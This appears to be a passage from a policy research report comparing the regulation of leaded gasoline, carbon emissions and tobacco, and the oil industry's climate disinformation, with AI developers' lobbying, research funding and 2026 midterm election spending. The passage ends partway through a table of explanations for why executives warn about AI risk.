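More than 70 carbon taxes and permit schemes exist. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, searched 16,748 articles and found 80 that measured a scheme's effect on emissions, giving 483 estimates across 21 schemes. Each estimate compares actual emissions with researchers' calculation of what they would have been without the carbon price, usually based on similar places or firms that did not face one.

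On average, emissions were 10.4% lower with a carbon price than without it (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 11.9%). However, journals prefer to publish striking results, which can inflate such an average. Among only the studies with enough data to detect a realistic effect, the average reduction was 6.8%. Of the original studies, 46% had a medium or high risk of bias, but leaving those out hardly changed the overall average.

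Across the schemes studied, higher prices did not go with larger reductions. China's pilot schemes cut emissions by 13.1% at prices below $8 a tonne, while the European Union's scheme cut them by 7.3% at an average of $20. Cuts were probably cheaper to make in China, and other climate policies there were weaker, so a low price could have a larger effect. Within a single country, raising the price still reduces emissions further. Fewer than ten studies covered schemes with average prices above $30, so little is known about the effect of high carbon prices.

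Many schemes also leave out most of the economy. The European scheme covers about 38% of emissions in its member countries. If the 7.3% reduction applies only to those emissions, it amounts to less than 3% of the total.

In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) looked for sudden drops in emissions and then for policies that could explain them, rather than choosing a policy and measuring its effect. They used a database of about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. For each country, they examined buildings, electricity, industry and transport separately, adjusted for economic growth, population and weather, and compared the trend with other countries. They found 69 large drops, averaging 19.4%, and 63 of them came within two years of a new or tighter policy.

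The remaining policies did not necessarily fail. The method could detect only large drops, of at least 4.5% to 13% depending on the case, and 70% of the matched drops coincided with more than one policy. In Britain, for example, emissions from power stations dropped sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price in 2013. But the government had also subsidized renewable energy, tightened air pollution standards and announced the end of coal power, so the drop can't be attributed to the price alone.

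Combinations of policies generally worked better than single measures. For instance, emissions from buildings fell by about 32% when governments combined bans on fossil-fuel heating and similar phase-outs with other policies, and by about 13% when they used the phase-outs alone. Taxes were the exception and often worked just as well alone.

All the successes together prevented between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Even the higher figure equals about 17 days of the world's current fossil emissions.

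### Where emissions stand

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuels and cement will produce 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year, 0.4% less than in 2025, mainly because the war with Iran disrupted oil supplies. Emissions from coal are still rising. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives the projection's range as a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so emissions may not fall at all. Deforestation, peat fires and other land-use changes bring the total to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

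Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. According to Carbon Brief, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise add. Governments paid for much of the early growth of these technologies, so regulation and subsidy are partly responsible for the slowdown, even though they haven't produced a lasting decline.

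### The American climate rollback

The EPA tried to regulate carbon dioxide under the Clean Air Act, which it had used against lead. In 2009 it issued the endangerment finding, a formal determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which gave it the legal basis to limit emissions from vehicles. On February 12, 2026, the agency withdrew the finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. On September 17 it published the repeal of most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants. Health and environmental groups have challenged the repeals in the federal appeals court in Washington (Johansson, 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*), which has yet to rule on either.

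Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* notes that these repeals end greenhouse gas regulation for the two largest sources of American emissions. The institute's researchers estimate that the repeals, together with a planned weakening of other vehicle pollution limits, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. The modeled figure depends on future electricity demand, among other things. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* reports that the September repeal lays the legal groundwork for the agency to give up climate regulation entirely, if the courts agree.

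A rule's age evidently offers little protection, since the endangerment finding had stood for 16 years, longer than the lead rules had existed when Reagan's officials reviewed them. By 1981, millions of cars needed unleaded gasoline and large refiners had invested in making it, so loosening the lead limits would have hurt companies as well as children. The 2024 power plant standards had given owners little time to make comparable investments. Australia's carbon tax was also short-lived, lasting two years before parliament repealed it.

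An AI rule that exists only as an agency's formal finding would be just as exposed to a change of government. It would be safer once developers had built their products around it and stood to lose money if it were repealed.

### Why the outcomes differed

Refiners could remove lead and still sell gasoline. In the final phase-down, they replaced about 40% of the lost octane, the fuel's resistance to knocking, through a refining process called isomerization. Other additives replaced about a third, and further refining processes replaced most of the rest. Drivers noticed little change except a different nozzle at the pump. But carbon dioxide comes from burning the fuel itself, so avoiding it usually means replacing the car, the furnace or the power station.

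This also explains the difference in cost. In the mid-1980s, drivers could get gasoline with practically no lead for an extra 2 cents a litre. Burning a litre of gasoline releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a tax of $50 a tonne would add nearly 12 cents to the price of a litre, or about 12% if gasoline costs $1 a litre. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues cite reviews in which a 1% price rise cuts fuel use by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run. At that rate, drivers would burn roughly 4% to 10% less gasoline, and most of the carbon would still reach the air.

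Safety rules for AI could resemble either case. A developer that has to test a model more thoroughly or protect it better against theft can still sell much the same product at a higher cost, as refiners did. Pacing is closer to carbon policy, because when a model is dangerous because it is so capable, the developer can't remove the danger without removing some of what customers pay for.

Regulators can limit emissions from many sources by regulating fuel suppliers instead of each emitter. More than 100 million American vehicles emitted lead, but the EPA only had to check the refineries, which numbered 324 in 1981. Governments could likewise tax carbon where fuel leaves the mine, well or refinery. Getting enough countries to act is harder. American children benefited from unleaded gasoline regardless of what other countries did, whereas a country that cuts carbon shares the benefit with everyone,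 a problem that the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements were meant to address. China now produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions, and India's are growing by 4.4% this year. Regulators of frontier AI would have few developers to check, but they would face the same international problem as regulators of carbon.

State ownership probably also makes carbon harder to regulate. A private power company burns less coal when coal becomes more expensive, to protect its profit. A state-owned company may pass the cost to the treasury, or sell electricity at a price fixed by politicians. Stechemesser and colleagues found no case in which carbon pricing, alone or combined with other policies, produced a large drop in emissions from electricity in developing economies, and they suggest that the lack of free markets may be one reason. They did not test ownership directly, and their sample of developing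 economies was small.

Finally, few people depended on lead. Removing it ruined the market for one additive, but oil companies, carmakers and drivers carried on. Fossil fuels provide heat, transport, wages and public revenue, so a government that restricts them quickly can lose the next election. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes Henderson's April 1925 prediction that leaded gasoline would be almost universal "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". He was right, but the country could still get rid of lead 50 years later because it had a cheap replacement.

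## How did tobacco and oil companies delay regulation?

Like Ethyl, cigarette and oil companies tried to influence what people believed about their products. Their internal papers show that they contested the evidence of harm, paid researchers, worked through front groups, lobbied politicians and donated to them, and offered weak voluntary codes in place of laws. Critics use the term "manufactured doubt" for a company's effort to make settled evidence of harm look uncertain.

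### The cigarette companies' plan

By late 1953, newspapers were reporting experiments on mice that linked cigarettes to cancer, three years after the large studies of hospital patients. On December 14, the heads of almost every major American cigarette manufacturer met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to Trinity College's *Fake News*, only Liggett stayed away, and the others met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton the next day. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the Plaza meeting to December 15 and quotes a Hill & Knowlton memo from later that month about "a serious problem of public relations".

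The tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fight the evidence together. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Hill & Knowlton ran it from offices in the Empire State Building, one floor above the committee's.

On January 4, 1954, the committee ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. *TIRC Announced*, which reproduces the text, counts 14 cigarette companies and trade associations as sponsors. The sponsors wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity",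 with advisers who had no stake in the industry.

A smoker could be reassured by this without rejecting the science, just by believing that scientists still disagreed and that the companies were looking into the matter. The promise of research also gave the companies a reason to ask for patience whenever a new study appeared.

The sugar industry had used a similar method. In 1943 it set up a foundation to fund research that supported its position, and in 1954 the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* argues that Hockett could then teach the tobacco companies what the sugar industry had learned.

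The 1954 statement is weak evidence of bad faith on its own. The American Cancer Society published its study of smokers' death rates only later that year, and the Surgeon General's report came ten years later. The companies' private writings from the 1960s are stronger evidence.

In July 1963, Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo about the Surgeon General's coming report. PBS Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* reproduces long passages from his memo. Yeaman wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. He hoped that research would clear cigarettes of causing cancer, but thought that "the odds are greatly against success".

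In the memo, Yeaman listed lung cancer among the findings he expected from the Surgeon General's committee. Frontline treats the memo as an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but Yeaman wanted the industry to challenge the committee's findings. Privately, he thought the industry would probably lose the scientific argument, and he hoped it would stop repeating in public that the link was "not proven". He recommended a huge research program to find and remove the harmful substances in smoke.

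Tobacco companies kept up the public argument about smoking and health. CSTS, a tobacco history center at the University of Alabama, has published a text from the late 1960s about the industry's plans. More than 13 bills to restrict cigarette sales and advertising were before Congress, and sales seemed to be slipping in some areas. People in the industry were discussing an advertising campaign to "re-establish the smoking and health controversy". The word "re-establish" suggests that the controversy had already ended among scientists.

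In a 1969 memo from Brown & Williamson's files, an unknown author wrote, "Doubt is our product," and explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* gives the memo's title as "Smoking and Health Proposal". In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organization, described its approach as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

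Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*, which quotes Panzer's memo, also explains how rival companies shared the cost. Each paid according to its share of the American cigarette market, so the firms with the most to lose paid the most. Competitors can evidently cooperate for decades when doing so protects their sales, but an agreement among AI developers to slow down would require them to give up sales, which is much harder.

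### What the oil industry knew

The oil industry's American Petroleum Institute (API) also heard about the danger early. In *How the Most Important Fact of Global Warming Has Been Obscured*, the historian Benjamin Franta traces the warnings to 1954, when scientists at the California Institute of Technology told the API that fossil fuels were probably raising the level of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller warned oil executives that the buildup would cause serious warming by the end of the century.

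The 1968 report that Bommasani and colleagues mention came from the Stanford Research Institute, which the API had hired to study six air pollutants. The institute's scientists, Elmer Robinson and R.C. Robbins, delivered it to an official on the API's air and water committee, according to the Center for International Environmental Law. Robinson and Robbins wrote that significant temperature changes were "almost certain to occur by the year 2000" and that the environmental damage could be severe. They advised the industry to develop ways of controlling carbon dioxide emissions.

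In 1979 the American Petroleum Institute (API) set up a task force to follow climate science. In February 1980 the Stanford engineer John Laurmann briefed its members, who included staff from Exxon, Texaco and Standard Oil of Ohio. He showed a slide with his predictions that warming would reach 1°C in 2005 and be barely noticeable, reach 2.5°C in 2038 with major economic consequences, and reach 5°C in 2067 with "globally catastrophic" effects.

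Six months later the API published a booklet on energy policy, *Two Energy Futures*. *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* (Franta, 2021) compares the booklet with its sources. The API acknowledged that some scientists expected carbon dioxide to warm the planet, but claimed that others, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, were more "sanguine" because they saw a cooling effect that would counteract it.

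Sagan and two colleagues had actually estimated that people had cooled the Earth by about 1°C over thousands of years by clearing forests and creating deserts, because bare land reflects more sunlight. They wrote that another degree of cooling was possible by 2100 only if people turned nearly all the world's land into desert, salt flats or cleared ground, and that even this would offset only part of the warming from fossil fuels.

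The API also quoted the World Coal Study, which several fossil fuel companies had supported, to argue that concern about the climate did not justify delaying the expansion of coal. The booklet contains nothing about Laurmann's briefing or the 1968 report.

Many historians say organized climate disinformation began in 1989, and some writers and industry representatives conclude that companies bear little blame for the lack of action before then. The 1980 booklet weakens that defense, but one booklet doesn't show how many people the API reached or persuaded. Franta has also worked as a consulting expert in climate lawsuits, where an earlier starting date would help the plaintiffs.

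### How accurate were Exxon's forecasts?

Exxon ran its own climate research program, so its scientists' forecasts can be compared with the warming that followed. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examines 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. It identifies 16 temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003, in seven internal memos and five papers. Twelve of them came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners.

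The researchers converted each graph into numbers and fitted a straight line to the predicted temperatures. They fitted another to the observed temperatures, from the year of the document until 2019 or the end of the forecast. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes included zero.

Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. Some graphs contained separate lines for high, middle and low emissions, so the researchers also counted each graph or table only once. By that count, 10 of 12 passed, or 83%. The study's headline figure of 63% to 83% is the share of projections that proved accurate.

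Even if a climate model is good, its forecast can miss because people burn more or less fuel than the forecast's author assumed. The researchers therefore also compared the warming with the amount of extra heat that greenhouse gases trapped. Twelve of the 16 projections and nine of the 12 graphs and tables passed this second test, or 75% of each.

Forecasts with wide error margins pass such tests more easily, so the researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's own models averaged 72%, compared with 69% for 18 academic and government projections. On average, the Exxon documents predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, and the academic and government models predicted 0.19°C.

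Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so Exxon's scientists did not keep their results secret. But those results contradicted what the company told the general public. A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, and the company did so for more than two decades.

| Subject | Exxon's scientists | The company in public |
|---|---|---|
| Human-caused warming | No company scientist suggested that it would not occur | Science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming (2000) |
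| When people could detect it | Around 2000, give or take five years | Uncertainties still limited any judgment of the human role (2004) |
| Climate models | One scientist called the company's modeling "state of the art" (1985) | Chief executive Rex Tillerson called climate models "not competent" (2013) |
| Global cooling | A 1977 briefing predicted the hottest climate in at least 150,000 years | A press release recalled fears of global cooling in the 1970s (2001) |

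Exxon had also worked out what the science meant for its business. Franta describes a 1979 internal study in which a company planner calculated that the world could burn only about 20% of its recoverable fossil fuels before carbon dioxide doubled. Two of the three researchers on the 2023 study have advised plaintiffs suing oil companies, but their data come from Exxon's own documents and public temperature records, so others can check the results.

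### Researchers, front groups, lobbyists and voluntary codes

Companies also paid outside researchers whom readers might take for independent experts. In 1983 and 1986 the International Advertising Association published reports on tobacco advertising bans under the name of J.J. Boddewyn. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* shows that Boddewyn did not disclose any personal link to the industry in either report. Boddewyn later agreed to testify to a New Zealand parliamentary committee on behalf of the country's tobacco institute, for $10,000 plus business-class travel. Legislators would have had less reason to discount an expert's opinion of an advertising ban than a cigarette company's.

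A front group is an organization that appears independent but works for the company or industry behind it. Companies can also recruit existing organizations for the same purpose. *Hiding in the Shadows* reports that when Massachusetts proposed to make cigarette companies disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris polled the public to find out which other industries it could most effectively bring into the dispute. The company then used trade associations and other businesses to create the appearance of broad local opposition, which made the cigarette rule look like a threat to business in general.

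The oil industry lobbied through the Global Climate Coalition, whose name did not reveal who funded it. DeSmog (2021), a website that campaigns against climate disinformation, identifies the API and Exxon as leading members and says that the coalition attacked climate scientists. Truthout's *Secretive Fossil Fuel Lobby Group Manipulated UN Climate Programs* describes hundreds of the coalition's briefings, minutes and letters from 1989 to 2002, when it disbanded. The documents show its lobbyists and industry-funded scientists trying to influence the United Nations' climate assessments.

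Around 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency was preparing an assessment of the risks of second-hand smoke, which would strengthen the case for indoor smoking bans. Philip Morris, which called one of its lobbying plans "sand in the gears", designed political and administrative tactics to delay the assessment, and Thomas Bliley, a congressman from Virginia, helped carry them out. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that the tactics delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. The agency never published a technical volume that was to accompany it. Tobacco companies also backed weak laws that would override stricter local ones.

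The effect of donations is harder to judge. Supran and colleagues note that Senator James Inhofe, who in 2003 called human-caused warming "far from settled", had received $2.3 million from oil and gas companies over his career. The money may have influenced him, or the companies may have supported a politician who already agreed with them. Either way, the money helped him stay in office.

*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* explains that tobacco companies promoted voluntary agreements on labels and marketing to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments, and then quietly got around them. In a 1989 planning document for a large British-based tobacco company, the authors acknowledged that these agreements did not work. Children in Britain still saw a great deal of tobacco marketing after the industry had agreed to limit it.

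In his 1963 memo, Yeaman had suggested that the companies voluntarily print a mild warning on cigarette packs. He expected the warning to help them in court as well, because they could argue that smokers who had read it had accepted the risk. A voluntary measure can still be useful if it requires the company to give something up and outsiders can check it, but the British agreements seem to have met neither condition.

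### Did these tactics cause the delay?

The documents prove that companies set out to delay regulation. It is harder to prove that they succeeded, because nobody can observe what governments would have done otherwise. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* states that tobacco disinformation led to significant delays, and many health researchers would agree. But researchers can rarely measure such delays. They could for the second-hand smoke assessment, but that assessment was only a step toward restrictions, and its delay of two and a half years was a small part of the decades that tobacco regulation took.

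Governments also had their own reasons to go slowly. Many voters smoked, tobacco supported farmers and factory workers, and governments collected tax on every pack. When the Surgeon General told an audience in North Carolina in the late 1960s that the state's tobacco economy mattered little compared with the lives lost, growers were furious. Politicians from places that depended on tobacco had reason to oppose restrictions without any prompting from Hill & Knowlton. Bliley represented Richmond, where Philip Morris made cigarettes.

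The same problem arises with oil. Carroll Wilson, the business professor who directed the World Coal Study, lobbied President Carter for a large increase in coal production, and G7 leaders adopted his recommendation in 1980. Wilson had support from fossil fuel companies, but the G7 countries had also just been through two oil crises, and many people mistakenly believed that petroleum would soon run short. Their governments would probably have wanted more coal even if the API had described the climate science honestly.

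According to Truthout, the State Department credited the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group, with leading President George W. Bush to reject the Kyoto climate treaty in 2001. This is the clearest sign of industry influence over climate policy, but officials may have been flattering the lobbyists. Kyoto already had little chance of ratification, because the Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that left out developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

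Sowing doubt did not always work either, since Congress still required a warning on cigarette packs. In the text that CSTS published, a cigarette distributor complains that people were believing the health authorities' "wild statistical claims". The companies' claims of success are also unreliable, since publicists like Panzer had a reason to exaggerate their achievements.

The tactics probably delayed regulation most where politicians already had another reason to hesitate. A senator who wanted to protect tobacco jobs could say that the science was unsettled, which sounded better than saying that jobs mattered more than lives. If so, manufactured doubt lengthened the delay but was not its only cause, and no study can cleanly separate its effect from the effects of jobs, taxes and smokers' votes.

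Even if oil companies caused only a small share of the delay, that share could matter for the climate. Researchers in the 1970s commonly estimated that replacing one energy source with another takes 50 years. In 1979 Laurmann calculated that immediate action could hold carbon dioxide to a peak of about 403 parts per million, and that waiting ten years would raise the peak by about 70. The level is now above 420 and still rising. But because replacement is slow, emissions would have stayed high for decades even if every oil company had told the truth.

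### How the documents came to light

The first large set of internal tobacco papers became public because Merrell Williams stole documents from a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson. In May 1994 an anonymous sender using the name "Mr. Butts" gave 1,381 of the company's documents, about 9,000 pages, to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. ABC broadcast the first national television story about them a week later. Glantz (2025) recalls in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* that the network did not name him as its source, because he wanted time to write about the documents before anybody sued. Brown & Williamson later sued the university to stop it from circulating the papers, and lost. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the first series of journal articles about the documents.

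State lawsuits then forced cigarette companies to release millions more pages, and a federal court later used the industry's records to find that the companies had committed fraud. The university opened a permanent archive in 2002. By July 2024 it held 17,240,661 tobacco documents but only 1,161 from the fossil fuel industry, according to Glantz (2024), in *UCSF releases 350k more Juul documents bringing total to over 2.2 million*. That is nearly 15,000 tobacco documents for every fossil fuel document, or about 13,000 without the 2.2 million from the e-cigarette company Juul.

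A small research group, the Climate Investigations Center, collected the fossil fuel papers over about two decades without the help of a comparable settlement. UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Fossil Fuel Collections* lists its sources as public records requests, company archives, lawsuits, and journalists and activists who shared their findings. Other archives also hold oil company papers, including some that ExxonMobil released itself, so the ratio describes only this library's holdings.

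Fewer of the oil companies' plans are public than the cigarette companies', so it is risky to conclude that oil companies did less to delay regulation. The small collection of oil documents could also make these companies look worse than they were, since journalists and activists tend to look for damaging papers. Supran and colleagues limited this problem by examining every internal Exxon document on global warming they knew was public, and all the peer-reviewed papers on the subject that the company had listed.

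## Do AI developers resist regulation in the same ways?

Historians can read the cigarette companies' internal memos, but AI developers' internal papers are mostly still private. Researchers who study AI developers' influence on regulation therefore have to rely on news reports, interviews, published CVs and official filings.

### News stories, interviews and research grants

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines news coverage for signs of regulatory capture. "Big AI" here means older technology companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon as well as newer developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper lists 27 "mechanisms" through which companies might gain influence, in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence on research and public debate.

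They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. They narrowed 24,629 Google News results to 181 relevant Reuters articles, then sampled from each period.

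The team counted 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common categories were influence on research and public debate, and evasion of the law, which includes breaking or stretching antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor rules. About half of the articles also contained an argument justifying the companies' influence. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and complaints about red tape (15). Disputing the evidence of harm, the cigarette companies' main tactic, is not among the 11 recurring arguments, although the list of mechanisms includes playing down risks.

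The count of 249 depends heavily on how the team chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. Discussion can correct oversights, but a different pair of readers might have settled on different labels.

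The list is also very broad. A company that honestly tells a legislator that a rule is badly written would count, because that is lobbying. The study is most useful as a catalog of what reporters have noticed. As Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, its design does not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these tactics changed a law.

An earlier study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting (influencing which issues policymakers discuss) as a way companies shape policy, and 13 named advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and seven thought companies benefited from their high status. These are impressions, and experts who read the same news may share the same mistakes. But the interviews and the news study both suggest that companies influence the debate about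 AI at least as often as they press for changes to a particular bill.

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) checked the CVs and websites of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. Among professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 19 of 33 (58%) had received such money. When they also counted past jobs at these companies and graduate funding from them, the figure was 32 of 33.

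Another 16 ethics researchers had published too little about their funding to classify, so 39% are confirmed to have received direct grants. The study's tables also weaken the suspicion that companies single out their critics for funding. Among all AI researchers at the four universities, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money, also 58%.

Money can influence researchers even when nobody intends it to, because a professor who needs a grant has a reason to choose questions that the funder likes. The tobacco industry steered research deliberately. Its research council, where lawyers often made the funding decisions, rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and paid for studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Abdalla and Abdalla know this from documents that came out in lawsuits. They have no comparable documents from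 technology companies and don't accuse those companies of a deliberate plan.

### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the government watchdog group POGO. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

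Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, both roughly their usual amounts. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

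These sums are tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading AI system, so a developer can multiply its lobbying budget with little effect on its finances.

Lobbying totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for. Anthropic has circulated its own draft of a federal AI law in Congress, and several developers lobbied in the fall for permission to slow down together. So some of this money was spent asking for regulation, though a company may ask for a weak law to prevent a stronger one, as cigarette companies did.

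In Europe, the evidence comes largely from campaigners. Birhane and colleagues cite Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels. After obtaining documents on the AI Act, the group concluded that technology companies had used direct pressure, covert groups and experts they had funded to weaken safety duties and win exemptions for some of their main products. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser at the French developer Mistral. Critics also complain that the code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies helped draft, grew weaker with each version until its protections for human rights were optional.

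When a draft is weakened after a lobbying campaign, the lobbying may not be the cause. European governments wanted AI companies of their own and worried about falling behind, and German officials discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology firms. Like politicians from tobacco-growing states, they had their own reasons to regulate the industry lightly.

### Money on both sides of the 2026 midterms

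AI companies and their backers also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate.

The two largest networks of AI super PACs took opposing positions on regulation. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, and that Anthropic's chief executive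 and researchers gave to Public First's super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend its money on elections.

Using federal filings, Gage counts $44.4 million in election spending by super PACs that want stricter AI rules, including some funded by unions and Democratic donors, and $27.9 million by those that favor light regulation. This contradicts the head of one AI safety nonprofit, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Other trackers include different committees and arrive at different totals.

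The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

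Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, so a candidate's party probably mattered more than AI money. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

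Local votes on data centers are a clearer sign of public opinion because the ballots had no party labels. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures. Those votes were about electricity bills and land as well as AI, so they don't show how many people want limits on frontier models.

Even when its candidates lose, a super PAC can influence legislators who fear it will spend against them next time. The cryptocurrency industry pioneered this approach, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that the industry's defeats in November have reduced that fear. The industry's main network advertised a success rate of about 92%, but it had mostly backed candidates who were sure to win, and about half its money went to losers. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that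 AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Cigarette companies shared a single lobbying institute, but the AI industry has split. People from two leading developers are paying for opposing campaigns, so legislators who want stricter rules can find rich allies in the industry. A similar split between large and small refiners helped save the American limits on lead in gasoline.

### Why would companies advertise their own dangers?

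In 1954 the cigarette companies told the public that there was no proof that their product was harmful. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter warning that AI might wipe out humanity. This is the biggest difference between the two industries' public behavior, and people explain it in four ways.

Executives may believe what they say. Anthropic and its staff have funded campaigns for binding rules on frontier developers, which would apply to Anthropic too. This is some evidence of sincerity, unless Anthropic expects the rules to hurt its competitors more.

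The warnings may also be marketing, since saying that a product could end civilization implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors. Among the general public, fear has not been good for business. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September poll in which more than 75% of Americans had concerns about AI's growth. But executives may not have expected this in 2023, and investors may have reacted differently from the public.

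Some critics think large AI developers that support regulation want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Leading the Future's backers hold that regulation entrenches the biggest companies. Suppose a law makes every developer pay $10 million for a safety audit. That adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model, but takes half the money of a startup that has $20 million. The startup would pay nothing if the law applied only to models that cost more than $500 million to train, and anyone can check a proposal's text for such an exemption. Andreessen and Horowitz, who are among the backers, invest in technology startups, so they also have a financial interest in the argument they make.

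Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the warnings distract from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. In 2021, European Commission documents on the risks of AI did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the executives' letter and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril also notes that the executives who called for a pause in March 2023, including Elon Musk, did not pause their own work.

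The sequence of events fits this explanation, but it fits others too. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and officials may have worried more about AI because it had become much better. Executives who kept working may have been insincere, or they may have believed that pausing alone would only let a rival take the lead, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Kayser-Bril's best evidence is that technology companies still try to raise doubt when accused of present harm. In a March 2026 trial over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against the companies' products was too weak. That case concerned social media, but a frontier AI developer could likewise dispute the harm its chatbot does today while warning about future catastrophes.

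Each explanation leads to different expectations about what companies write in private and which rules they support.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning | Private papers express the same fears, and the company gives up revenue because of them | Executives dismiss the danger in private |
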